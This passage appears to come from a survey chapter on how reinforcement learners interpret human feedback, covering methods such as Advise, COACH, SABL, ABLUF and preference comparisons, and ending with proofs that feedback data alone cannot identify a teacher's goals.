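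Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with methods that turn the same labels into numbers, using a simulated teacher and small versions of two arcade games. They scored each method on a scale from 0, the result of learning without a teacher, to 1, the best possible result. When the teacher labelled every move correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Adding the labels to the game's rewards scored 0.54 and 0.11, and using them only as a bonus when choosing an action scored 0.58 and 0.16.

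When the teacher commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time, Advise still did better than the bonus method in Frogger, with 0.22 against 0.09. It did worse in Pac-Man, with 0.13 against 0.25.

Advise had an advantage in these tests because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C, while they tuned the other methods for a perfect teacher and then kept those settings. They defended this by arguing that C describes only the teacher, whereas the other methods' settings also depend on the game and need retuning each time. They supported this with a larger version of Frogger, in which Advise did about as well as before and the other methods did hardly better than learning without a teacher.

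They also tried giving Advise the wrong C. When the true value was 0.8 and the learner assumed 0.55, it learned about as slowly as it would have alone, because a learner that assumes a C close to 0.5 treats the feedback as almost uninformative. Assuming a perfect teacher slightly sped up learning in these games, but in general it can lead to a worse policy, especially if feedback is rare.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues then tested Advise with real people in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). Twenty-six volunteers judged the same recorded Pac-Man games, and the learner assumed a C of 0.7. On two boards, learners trained on the volunteers' labels scored 462 and 413 on average, compared with 444 and 372 for learners trained by a simulated teacher and 426 and 354 for learners without a teacher. The volunteers accepted several ways of winning, while the simulated teacher accepted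 only one and marked other good moves as wrong.

Advise fails when a teacher repeats the same mistake, because its formula treats every label as independent evidence. Cederborg and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. At C = 0.8, five mistaken disapprovals of a good move would leave the learner about 99.9% sure that the move was bad. A teacher who praises improvement causes a similar problem. If a mediocre move earns five approvals while the robot is bad at the task, the teacher has to disapprove of it five times later just to bring the probability back to a half.

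### The press as a measure of improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, for teachers who judge each move against the learner's usual behaviour. They model such a teacher's feedback as the advantage

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

where Q^π is the total reward that the learner can expect if it takes action a and then carries on as usual, and V^π is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Actor-critic algorithms normally have a component, the critic, that estimates this difference. COACH uses the teacher instead and directly adjusts the parameters θ that determine how often the learner takes each action:

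$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

A positive press makes the action more likely, a negative press makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Suppose the robot can turn left, turn right or go straight, and the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its preference score. If the three actions start out equally likely and α = 0.3, one press of +1 after a left turn raises the probability of turning left from 33% to 40% and lowers the other two to 30% each. If the robot already turns left 99% of the time, the same press has almost no effect.

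If the feedback equals the advantage, the average update points in the direction that most increases the expected total reward, so the learner reaches a policy that no small change would improve. The teacher doesn't have to get V exactly right, since adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state doesn't change the average update. But the teacher has to know what the learner usually does, and in practice can only estimate this by watching.

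Because teachers respond slowly, COACH applies each press to the move from a fixed number of steps earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues set this delay to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, on their robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which combines COACH with deep networks, used a delay of one step, just over a second. The right delay depends on both the teacher and the task, so a designer still has to choose it by hand.

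COACH can also spread a press over earlier moves with a trace, a running record that fades at a rate λ. On the robot, the influence of an ordinary press halved for about every 0.45 seconds further back a move was, while the influence of a +4 press took nearly four minutes to halve. The trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, led it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder on its own. COACH learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that combined several skills. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how COACH worked, so this is weak evidence about ordinary teachers.

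The grid-world test that exposed Q-learning's loops also included TAMER and COACH. MacGlashan and colleagues ran each algorithm 99 times with each of three simulated teachers:

| Algorithm | Teacher gives only the task's rewards | Teacher also praises each correct move | Teacher reports improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned the route | Avoided ending the trial | Struggled for a long time, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 trials |
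| TAMER | Could fail to learn | Learned slightly better than COACH | Started very badly, and 29% of runs never improved |
| COACH | Did poorly without a trace, reasonably with one | Learned well | Learned best |

Each algorithm did best with the teacher its designers had in mind, and COACH adapted best to the other teachers. The test put TAMER at a slight disadvantage, though. The update rule that MacGlashan and colleagues print for their simplified version of TAMER adds each piece of feedback to a running total instead of correcting a prediction, and that version took random actions a fifth of the time.

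Shah and colleagues found a weakness in COACH too. It ignores the discount factor, so it learns as if later rewards counted in full. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH goes left whatever the teacher's discount factor is.

Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges with a teacher who gives the task's rewards, one who gives 1 for moves they agree with and 0 for others, and one who reports the advantage. But it may converge to a policy that is only locally optimal, and the proof for the second teacher again assumes that correct moves keep earning 1 forever. On their 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three teachers, including the one with whom Q-learning had failed in the earlier test. The rankings therefore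 depend heavily on the test task.

### What a silent teacher means

Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers said nothing about 30% of the moves they watched. Q-learning records silence as a reward of zero. TAMER and Advise both ignore it, TAMER because the teacher may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. These rules throw away information if the teacher is using silence on purpose. Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) note that some trainers withhold a reward to signal failure, and others withhold punishment to signal success.

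Loftin and colleagues (2014) built this into the learner in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. Their algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), has parameters for how often the teacher stays silent after a correct move and after an incorrect one. If a teacher is silent after 80% of correct moves and 20% of incorrect ones, and we ignore the teacher's mistakes, silence multiplies the odds that a move was correct by 0.8/0.2 = 4, as an approval does in Advise when C is 0.8. If the teacher is instead silent after 20% of correct moves and 80% of incorrect ones, silence divides the odds by 4.

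SABL must be given the teacher's habit in advance, but a second version, I-SABL, infers it with expectation maximisation. The learner uses its current guess about the right actions to estimate how often the teacher stays silent after good and bad moves, then uses those estimates to improve its guess, and repeats.

This is a small version of the circular dependence between task and meaning, and explicit feedback gives the learner a place to start. If the teacher has pressed "bad" twelve times and "good" never, the learner can identify some bad moves and notice that this teacher usually marks them, so silence probably means approval. Loftin and colleagues found that people did use various strategies. In a task where each choice was independent of the others, both algorithms learned faster than algorithms that treated the feedback as numbers.

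Cederborg and colleagues tested both fixed interpretations of silence. Treating silence as approval worked better than treating it as disapproval, even after they had told the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. This might suggest that people naturally stay silent when they are satisfied.

But the recorded moves were much better than random play, so copying them helped a learner whatever the volunteers thought. A learner that marked every recorded move as good did better than one that marked every move as bad. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the silent volunteers meant. It does show that instructions can backfire. On both boards, learners did worse with labels from people who had been told that silence would count as approval than with labels from people who had been told nothing about it.

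### Learning how tolerant the teacher is

I-SABL still assumes that the teacher approves only of the best action, apart from occasional slips. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, point out that people are often unsure which action is best and praise one that is close enough. In their model, the probability of praise falls with the distance between the action a and the teacher's preferred action λ:

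$$p_+(a)=\mu_+e^{-(a-\lambda)^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad p_-(a)=\mu_-\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)e^{-(a-\lambda)^2/2\sigma^2}\big]$$

The teacher stays silent with the remaining probability. The parameter μ₊ is the chance of praise for the perfect action, μ₋ is close to the chance of criticism for a terrible one, and σ measures how tolerant the teacher is. The small constant ε, which He and colleagues set to 0.01, lets the teacher occasionally criticize even the perfect action. If μ₊ is 0.8, μ₋ is 0.6 and σ is 1, an action one step from the perfect one earns praise 49% of the time, criticism 24% and silence 27%. Two steps away, it earns praise 11% of the time and criticism 52%.

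The ABLUF algorithm learns the preferred actions and the teacher's habits together. It first holds σ fixed and finds the preferred actions that best explain all the feedback so far, averaging over every possible value of μ₊ and μ₋. It then adjusts σ so that the model's predictions match the teacher's record. For example, if a teacher has praised the apparent favourite 90% of the time and its neighbour 50%, the predicted chance of praise for the neighbour should be 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the chance for the favourite.

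In one study, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. ABLUF needed fewer steps than I-SABL and ended closer to the best policy. The setting favoured ABLUF, because the researchers made the dog's chance of catching a rat fall with distance along the same kind of curve they used in their model of the teacher.

The second study is more convincing because people judged something they could feel. Forty students taught a system how bright they wanted a lamp for reading, watching videos and talking, with ten possible levels. ABLUF needed an average of 6.0 steps for each situation, I-SABL needed 8.2, and a method that scored the feedback as 1, 0 or −1 needed 14.7. Students who set the lamp themselves took 7.9 steps, since they had to compare similar levels to find the one they liked.

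### A list of teachers written in advance

These algorithms can learn about their teacher, but only the things their designers did not fix in advance. I-SABL can learn what a teacher's silence means because its designers have already told it what "good" and "bad" mean. ABLUF can learn how tolerant a teacher is because its model assumes that every teacher praises the preferred action most and criticises it least. If someone swaps the buttons for praise and criticism, neither algorithm can discover this, however much feedback it receives, and ABLUF would become more confident that the person prefers the action they like least.

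He and colleagues tested ABLUF on simulated teachers who didn't fit its model, and it still beat I-SABL. They generated the teachers' habits at random, except that the best action had to be the most likely to earn praise and the least likely to earn criticism. The test is good evidence that the exact shape of the curve doesn't matter much, but the restriction excludes teachers whose signals have an unfamiliar meaning.

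The model also needs actions that can be placed on a scale. Lamp settings can, but it is hard to say whether turning left is closer to turning right or to going straight.

The list also omits teachers who judge improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues observe that TAMER, SABL and policy shaping all assume that feedback does not depend on the learner's current behaviour. If a teacher praises a second-best move early on and criticises it later, a learner with a tolerance parameter will probably infer that the teacher is vague, even though the teacher is judging progress precisely.

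A designer could extend the list to include teachers who judge improvement and teachers who swap the buttons. The learner would then need more feedback to tell them apart, and in some cases no amount would be enough. In Advise, a teacher with C = 0.8 who thinks left is right at a two-way junction produces the same pattern of labels as a teacher with C = 0.2 who thinks left is wrong. Griffith and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing C before the lesson starts.

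## Feedback formats that are easier to interpret

Advise, COACH and ABLUF try to interpret whatever signal the teacher gives. A designer can instead ask the teacher for feedback that needs less interpretation. A score of 6 out of 10 means little until the learner knows how the teacher uses the scale. If the teacher watches two clips and picks the better one, almost everyone would agree on what the choice means. The learner still has to assume something about how people choose, but it doesn't need to know where each person's scale starts or how wide it is.

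### Picking the better of two clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their system runs three processes at once. The policy acts in a simulated world and uses standard reinforcement learning to try to maximise the reward predicted by a neural network, the reward model. A person sees pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal or skips the pair. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far. New answers therefore change what the policy tries to do, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

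Fitting the reward model requires a formula that connects rewards to picks. Christiano and colleagues used the choice formula that underlies RLHF, often called the Boltzmann model, and applied it to the total reward in each clip:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, and r̂ is the reward model's estimate for a single step. The prediction depends only on the gap between the clips' total estimated rewards, so the predicted chance that the person picks the clip with the higher total is 73% whether the totals are 3 and 2 or 13 and 12. If the person picks the other clip, training moves the two totals closer together.

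People also make mistakes on easy questions, but the formula treats such mistakes as nearly impossible when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random. Under this assumption, a gap of 1 implies a 71% chance of picking the better clip, and the chance never exceeds 95%, however large the gap. One careless click on an obvious pair then distorts the reward model much less.

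The contractors who made the comparisons read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers were enough to train agents that nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, were more mixed. Human answers usually worked about as well as the same number of answers from a simulated perfect judge, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the game's own reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

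The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function was available. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. But they gave this feedback themselves, and each robotics result with human feedback came from a single run, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much the outcome depends on who is judging.

Continuing the comparisons throughout training matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

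They also tested whether comparisons are easier to learn from than scores, by giving the learner the exact total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither format was consistently better. The scores came from the simulator, so this test measured how well a network learns from exact scores, not from human ratings. The researchers report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they give no measurements.

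### What a comparison leaves open

Comparisons avoid the problem of people choosing different zero points, because a harsh judge and a generous judge who agree about which clip is better give the same answer. But a learner that adds up rewards needs a zero point, and comparisons do not provide one.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain the consequence in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose a robot is three steps from a door, each step has a reward of −1, and the task ends at the door. Walking straight there is best, with a total reward of −3. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes each step earn 1, so the robot should now avoid the door for as long as possible. Yet the total for every two-step clip rises by 4, so the differences between clips' totals stay the same, and the two reward functions predict the same answer to every question comparing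 clips of that length.

The constant does no harm if every attempt lasts equally long, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. But many tasks end on success or failure, so attempts vary in length. Knox and colleagues found that learners using the standard formula did catastrophically badly in grid worlds that end this way, with both simulated and human answers.

Christiano and colleagues made all episodes in their experiments the same length, because the end of an episode can reveal information about the task. If a robot fell over, the episode continued and the robot received a penalty that it had to learn about. Using a fixed length also kept the reward's undetermined zero point from affecting which behavior scored best.

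*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes another remedy, treating a finished attempt as continuing forever with a reward of 0 per step. For example, one clip might show the robot entering the door on its first step and then resting, while another shows it walking for two steps. If each step the robot takes has a reward of −1, the totals are −1 and −2, so the person should usually pick the first clip. If each has a reward of 1, the totals are 1 and 2, so the person should usually pick the second. The answers now distinguish the two reward functions because the designer has set the reward after finishing to 0.

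Another difficulty is that people may not judge a clip by the rewards collected in it. Suppose again that each step costs 1, and that one clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the door while another shows it taking two steps away. Both total −2, so the formula predicts a coin toss, but almost anyone would pick the first. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

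$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

V* is the largest total reward the robot can still collect from a given state, and this version of the formula assumes that the task involves no chance. For a robot that starts three steps from the door, walking two steps towards it has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0. Walking two steps away has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. If we put these regrets into the Boltzmann formula, with lower regret counting as better, the person picks the clip of the robot walking towards the door 98% of the time.

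In a delivery game on a grid, regret predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did, and led to better policies. But the regret model assumes that the judge can recognise good play, and Knox and colleagues accept that this will be less true where people have less expertise. TAMER similarly assumes that an attentive teacher considers where a move leads.

### Guidance and advice

Teachers can use a comparison to show the learner which of two attempts is better, but they often want to tell it what to do next. People teaching the robot Sophie had no separate way to do this, so they praised bowls and trays that it had not yet touched. Thomaz and colleagues then modified Sophie to accept guidance about its next actions as well as rewards, and a second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

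The separate channel helps because praise and advice need different rules. Praise should change the learner's estimate of the move it has just made, while advice such as "use the bowl" should affect the move it is about to make. If the teacher sends both through one slider, the learner has to guess which rule to apply. With two channels, it can choose the rule based on the channel, provided people use each one for the right kind of message.

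Richer advice brings back the original difficulty, because the learner must first know what the advice means. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2021) deal with this in stages. One of their tasks is to steer a simulated point through a maze. A coach can give the exact direction at every step or, less often, a compass direction or a waypoint such as "3 across, 4 up".

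In the grounding phase, the agent receives the simplest advice as an extra input, along with a reward for following it. The agent does not know at first what the advice means, but through ordinary reinforcement learning it soon learns which action the advice refers to. This is much easier than learning to solve a maze.

The agent can then learn a more abstract form of advice without further rewards. The coach guides it through training tasks with the simple advice while the system records what the abstract advice would have been at each moment. Supervised learning then trains a new policy to take the same actions when it sees only the abstract advice. This method was necessary for some forms of advice. For example, a simulated four-legged robot hardly improved when learning the meaning of waypoints from rewards alone.

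In the improvement phase, the coach uses advice to guide the agent through new tasks, and another policy learns to copy the successful behaviour without advice. The evaluation phase tests that policy on its own.

In 10-by-10 mazes, agents coached with waypoints relative to their own position succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 64% for agents that copied demonstrations and 11% for ordinary reinforcement learning after the same number of training steps. Across four mazes, the best form of advice needed about an eighth as much supervision as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as much as step-by-step rewards, including the supervision used in the grounding phase.

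These ratios count a waypoint, a demonstrated action and a reward as one unit each, although they do not take a person the same effort. The ratios also don't show that, with a million units of supervision, ordinary reinforcement learning became nearly perfect in the two smaller mazes for the four-legged robot, while the coached agents levelled off at a lower success rate. The trials with human coaches had only two or three runs per condition, and the coaches were Berkeley researchers. In a grid world with doors and keys, human coaching did slightly worse on average than human demonstrations.

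The whole sequence depends on the reward for obeying. A program supplied this reward, so the agent never had to interpret a person's praise, but the designers had to write a program that could tell whether the agent had followed the advice. Watkins and colleagues also note that the agent can learn to respond to something other than the advice. If it hears "open the door" only when a door is in front of it, it may learn to open any door it meets and ignore the words.

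### Learning rewards from what people say

People can also give feedback in ordinary language. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021) let teachers type whatever they liked. In their game, the learner has eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Only the teacher can see the values, and the teacher sends the learner messages after each round.

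Their method turns each message into a number for how positive it is, called the sentiment, and a list of the features it refers to. The form of the message determines the list. "Keep it up excellent" refers to everything the learner has just collected, "Top left would have been better" refers to the objects in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" refers to yellow objects. The learner then assumes that the sentiment ζ is roughly the value of those features:

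$$\zeta\sim\mathcal N(f\cdot w,\ \sigma^2)$$

Here f measures how much the message concerns each feature, w contains the values the learner wants to find, and σ² is the noise variance. The learner starts with a prior for each value centered on 0 with a variance of 25, and sets σ² to 0.5.

If the teacher says that blue squares are valuable, with a sentiment of 13, the learner's estimate for blue squares rises to 12.7 and no other estimate changes. If a new learner instead collects three pink squares and two yellow circles, and the teacher says "great job" with a sentiment of 17, the learner has to divide the praise between them. Its estimates rise to 18.9 for pink squares and 12.6 for yellow circles. If the yellow circles were a mistake that the teacher kindly overlooked, the learner now rates them as valuable.

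This helps explain a result from simulations that replayed people's messages. The best learner reached 58% of the maximum score when it received only descriptions, 50% with only evaluations of its behaviour and 32% with only instructions about what it should have done.

These messages came from games played by 104 pairs of people. Evaluations appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. Teachers began with descriptions and moved to praise and criticism as the learner improved, so the most informative messages tended to come when the learner knew least.

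Sumers and colleagues built three learners and paired them with 148 new people. The "literal" learner uses only what the message states. The "pragmatic" learner also makes two assumptions about how people talk. If a message names something without giving an opinion, such as "pink circles", it treats the message as praise, and it lowers its estimates for anything the teacher did not mention. The third learner is a neural network that learned the whole mapping from messages to rewards. Sumers and colleagues report that the literal learner earned 34.7% of the best possible score on average, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners earned 44.3%, but they could also see their score, so the comparison slightly favors them.

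These learners also need prior information. The literal and pragmatic ones use a dictionary of positive and negative words tuned for social media, lists of synonyms for colours and shapes, and 685 messages that the researchers labelled by form. The network learned from 388 games in which the researchers knew the true values because they had assigned them, which amounts to calibration. It handled unfamiliar teachers reasonably well, but it misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

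| Format | What the person does | What the learner must assume | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score or praise | Judges one move or clip | It knows the person's zero and scale, and neither moves | Learners loop to collect praise, and standards drift |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two clips | Picks depend on the gap in reward or regret | The zero stays unknown, and close pairs produce unstable picks |
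| Demonstration or correction | Performs the task or repairs an attempt | The person can do the task well | People can recognise a good backflip but can't perform one for the robot |
| Guidance beside rewards | Points to what the learner should do next | People keep advice and verdicts apart | Advice finds its way back into the rewards |
| Staged advice | Gives a direction, waypoint or subgoal | Earlier training tied the advice to the right actions | The learner ties the advice to something that merely came with it |
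| Free comments | Says anything | Word lists or labelled examples cover this person's speech | Unusual phrasing, and praise that covers mistakes too |

### Which formats give reliable answers

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave strictly fewer possible reward functions than demonstrations or corrections do. A demonstration shows only that one path is at least as good as the others from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can rank any two paths. But the proof concerns what each format can reveal in total. Watkins and colleagues object to comparisons because each answer gives the learner only one bit of information.

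In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Other formats matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions, which assign a value to a whole group of similar situations, generally produced the best agents and held up best when the researchers added noise. A reward model that closely tracked the true reward did not necessarily produce a better agent, so accuracy on held-out judgements is a poor guide to which format works.

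This is good evidence that learners can use other formats, but much weaker evidence about which format to ask people for. The simulated descriptions were averages of the true reward, far more precise than anything a person would say, and the simulated scores came from one consistent scale. The study therefore left out the main reasons for preferring comparisons, which are that people's scales differ from person to person and drift over time. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from real people.

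People's comparisons are less stable than their simplicity suggests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could be chance, but the researchers were concerned enough to test their models only on the stronger preferences.

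Pooling many people's answers helps a great deal because individual mistakes tend to cancel out in an average. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected choices between chatbot answers that contained advertisements in different places, then repeatedly split the choices into random halves and estimated the preferred placements from each half. The two sets of estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they were not. Pooling is useful for learning what a population prefers, but it doesn't help a robot that has only one teacher, and it can't remove a mistake that most people share.

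*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review, which found that the methods sections of most major RLHF papers give no statistics on how much raters agreed.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that some answers express no preference, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion. They analysed two datasets that developers use for RLHF research. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. These figures come largely from ratings, so they are less direct evidence against comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

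An old finding from psychology is that people may choose A over B and yet give B the higher score. If so, scores and comparisons do not always measure the same latent reward, and changing the format can change the answer as well as make it easier to interpret.

Repeating the questions can expose some of these problems, but not a rater who understands the question differently from the developer. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. A rater who always looks for information will answer consistently, so the learner will have no sign that the developer meant something else.

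## What feedback data alone cannot reveal

If a rater misreads "helpful", collecting more of their answers would not expose the mistake. The problem is worse for a learner that tries to work out for itself what the feedback means. The issue is identifiability, or whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. If two worlds with different goals produce identical data, no algorithm can use that data to tell them apart, however much the teacher provides.

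### Feedback that repeats what the learner already knows

Suppose a robot turns left at a junction and the teacher replies, "You turned left at the junction." The teacher describes every move this way. The feedback is accurate but useless, because the robot already knew where it was and what it did, and the teacher would say the same thing whether they wanted it to turn left or right.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) uses an example to prove that a learner cannot succeed without further assumptions. The feedback in the example consists of the situation and the action, which together determine whether the action was right. Anyone who knew the goal could therefore use the feedback to judge the action. But the learner doesn't know the goal, and for every world in which its algorithm finds the right policy, there is another with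 identical data in which the same algorithm fails.

Real feedback usually reflects both which action was taken and whether it was right. If a computer guesses the number a person is thinking of and shows its guess on a screen, a brain recording will reflect both the number on the screen and the person's reaction to it. Xie and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with ten situations and ten numbered actions, each right in exactly one situation. After a wrong action, the signal is that action's number, and after a right one, it is the next number up. A signal of 2 therefore means "wrong" after action 2 and "right" after action 1.

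A learner that assumes each signal has a single meaning will badly misjudge policies here. Perfect play produces all ten signals equally often, as random play does, so it looks no better than random whatever the learner takes the signals to mean. Always choosing action 1 produces signal 1 in nine situations out of ten, so a learner that takes signal 1 to be approval will rate this policy as excellent, though it is wrong nine times out of ten.

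The learner can avoid this by letting the meaning of a signal depend on the action. It will then detect that action 1 produces a 1 in nine situations and a 2 in the tenth, so it can separate the two verdicts but still can't determine which one is good.

### Swapping good and bad

The cube robot's teacher said "dog" and "cat". Suppose a similar teacher stands at a junction and picks the wrong word one time in ten. Two quite different teachers would then sound the same:

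| | Teacher wants left, "dog" means correct | Teacher wants right, "dog" means incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on turning left | Correct | Incorrect |
| Verdict on turning right | Incorrect | Correct |
| How often the robot hears "dog" after turning left | 90% | 90% |
| How often the robot hears "dog" after turning right | 10% | 10% |

If the robot starts out thinking that the two teachers are equally likely, it will still think so after a million turns. This is the sign ambiguity, and it does not depend on the numbers in the table. Let R be the probability that action a is correct in situation s. The probability of hearing signal e is

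$$p(e\mid s,a)=R\;p(e\mid a,\text{correct})+(1-R)\;p(e\mid a,\text{incorrect})$$

If we replace R with 1 − R and exchange the meanings of the signals, the two terms swap places and the sum stays the same. Xie and colleagues conclude that for every possible world, there is another in which R is reversed but the feedback is the same. When signals can mean different things after different actions, we can make the swap separately for each action, so ten actions allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 interpretations that fit the feedback equally well.

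Because the learner maximises whatever it labels "good", swapping the labels gives it the worst policy instead of the best. In many other learning problems, a swap would matter little. An algorithm that sorts photographs into two piles has mostly succeeded even if it can't identify which pile is "cats".

A short list of possible tasks can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a teacher wants a robot to stop on one of three squares in a corridor and gives feedback using two words whose meanings the robot doesn't know. If the target is the left end, every step left earns one word and every step right earns the other. A teacher who wanted the right end and used the words with opposite meanings would give the same feedback, so the robot can never tell the two ends apart. If the target is the middle, a step inward from either end earns the same word. A teacher who uses words consistently would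 not give this feedback for either end, and "anywhere but the middle" is not on the list, so the robot can identify the middle with certainty.

### Why sorting the signals does not help

In their 2021 paper, Xie and colleagues prove that a learner cannot, in general, succeed by first grouping similar feedback signals without considering the task and then working out which group is good. Such a method might put smiles in one group and frowns in another.

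In one setup, a learner sees a handwritten digit, picks one of ten labels for it, and receives an image of another handwritten digit as feedback. In one possible world, a correct label always brings a 3, and a wrong label brings one of the other nine digits at random. There are ten such worlds, with a different digit meaning "correct" in each.

A learner guessing at random is right 10% of the time. In the world where 3 means "correct", a 3 therefore appears 10% of the time. Each of the other nine digits appears in a ninth of the remaining 90%, which is also 10%. The same calculation applies in all ten worlds, so they produce identical collections of pictures.

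Even with unlimited data, a clustering algorithm that sorts the pictures perfectly into ten piles has to value the piles the same way in every world. If it values them all equally, the learner has no basis for choosing between labels. Otherwise, some pile gets the lowest value, and in the world where that digit means "correct", the learner will avoid correct labels and get everything wrong.

This limit is less severe than the sign ambiguity, because it applies only to learners that study the signals in isolation. A learner can do better if it also records which digit it was asked to label and which label it chose. In the world where 3 means "correct", it can make the signal a 3 every time by always choosing the right label, but no policy can make any other signal appear more than one time in nine on average. The connection between the learner's choices and the signals is therefore informative,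 which is a good reason to learn the task and the meaning together. Clustering can still work in easy cases, and Xie and colleagues accept that it would have solved the version in their experiments, where a correct label produced a 1 and a wrong one produced a 0.

### The same conduct fits many goals

A similar limit applies to inferring people's goals from any of their behaviour, including the feedback they give. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions, with all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

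A woman who eats a slice of cake every afternoon may like cake and act on that preference. She may also hate cake and always do the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing at all and eat by reflex. Or she may care more about her health than about cake but keep giving in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

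Their result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. That includes what she would say if someone asked her about cake, so asking her doesn't help unless the observer assumes that her answers are sincere and mean what they seem to mean. Compromise isn't safe either, because whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

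When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour can be used to generate that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The empty explanation "she wants nothing and just behaves like this" is hardly any longer than that program, so it is among the simplest. The true explanation also has an opposite of almost the same length, because reversing both the goals and the planner takes only two minus signs.

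These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation must be much longer than the empty ones, because it has to include details about the person's biases. For example, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation would also be among the simplest, but simplicity still couldn't distinguish it from the empty explanations or from its own opposite.

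In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she decides to call his bet. If she wants his money, she may have calculated that her cards are probably better. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, she may have decided from his confidence that his cards are better. These opposite goals lead to the same move. Examining her reasoning might show which goal she had, but an observer would first have to know what the symbols in it stood for.

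People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Their result shows that a learner needs some assumptions of this kind and can't get them from observation alone, but it doesn't show that goals are unknowable.

### Learning people's biases together with their goals

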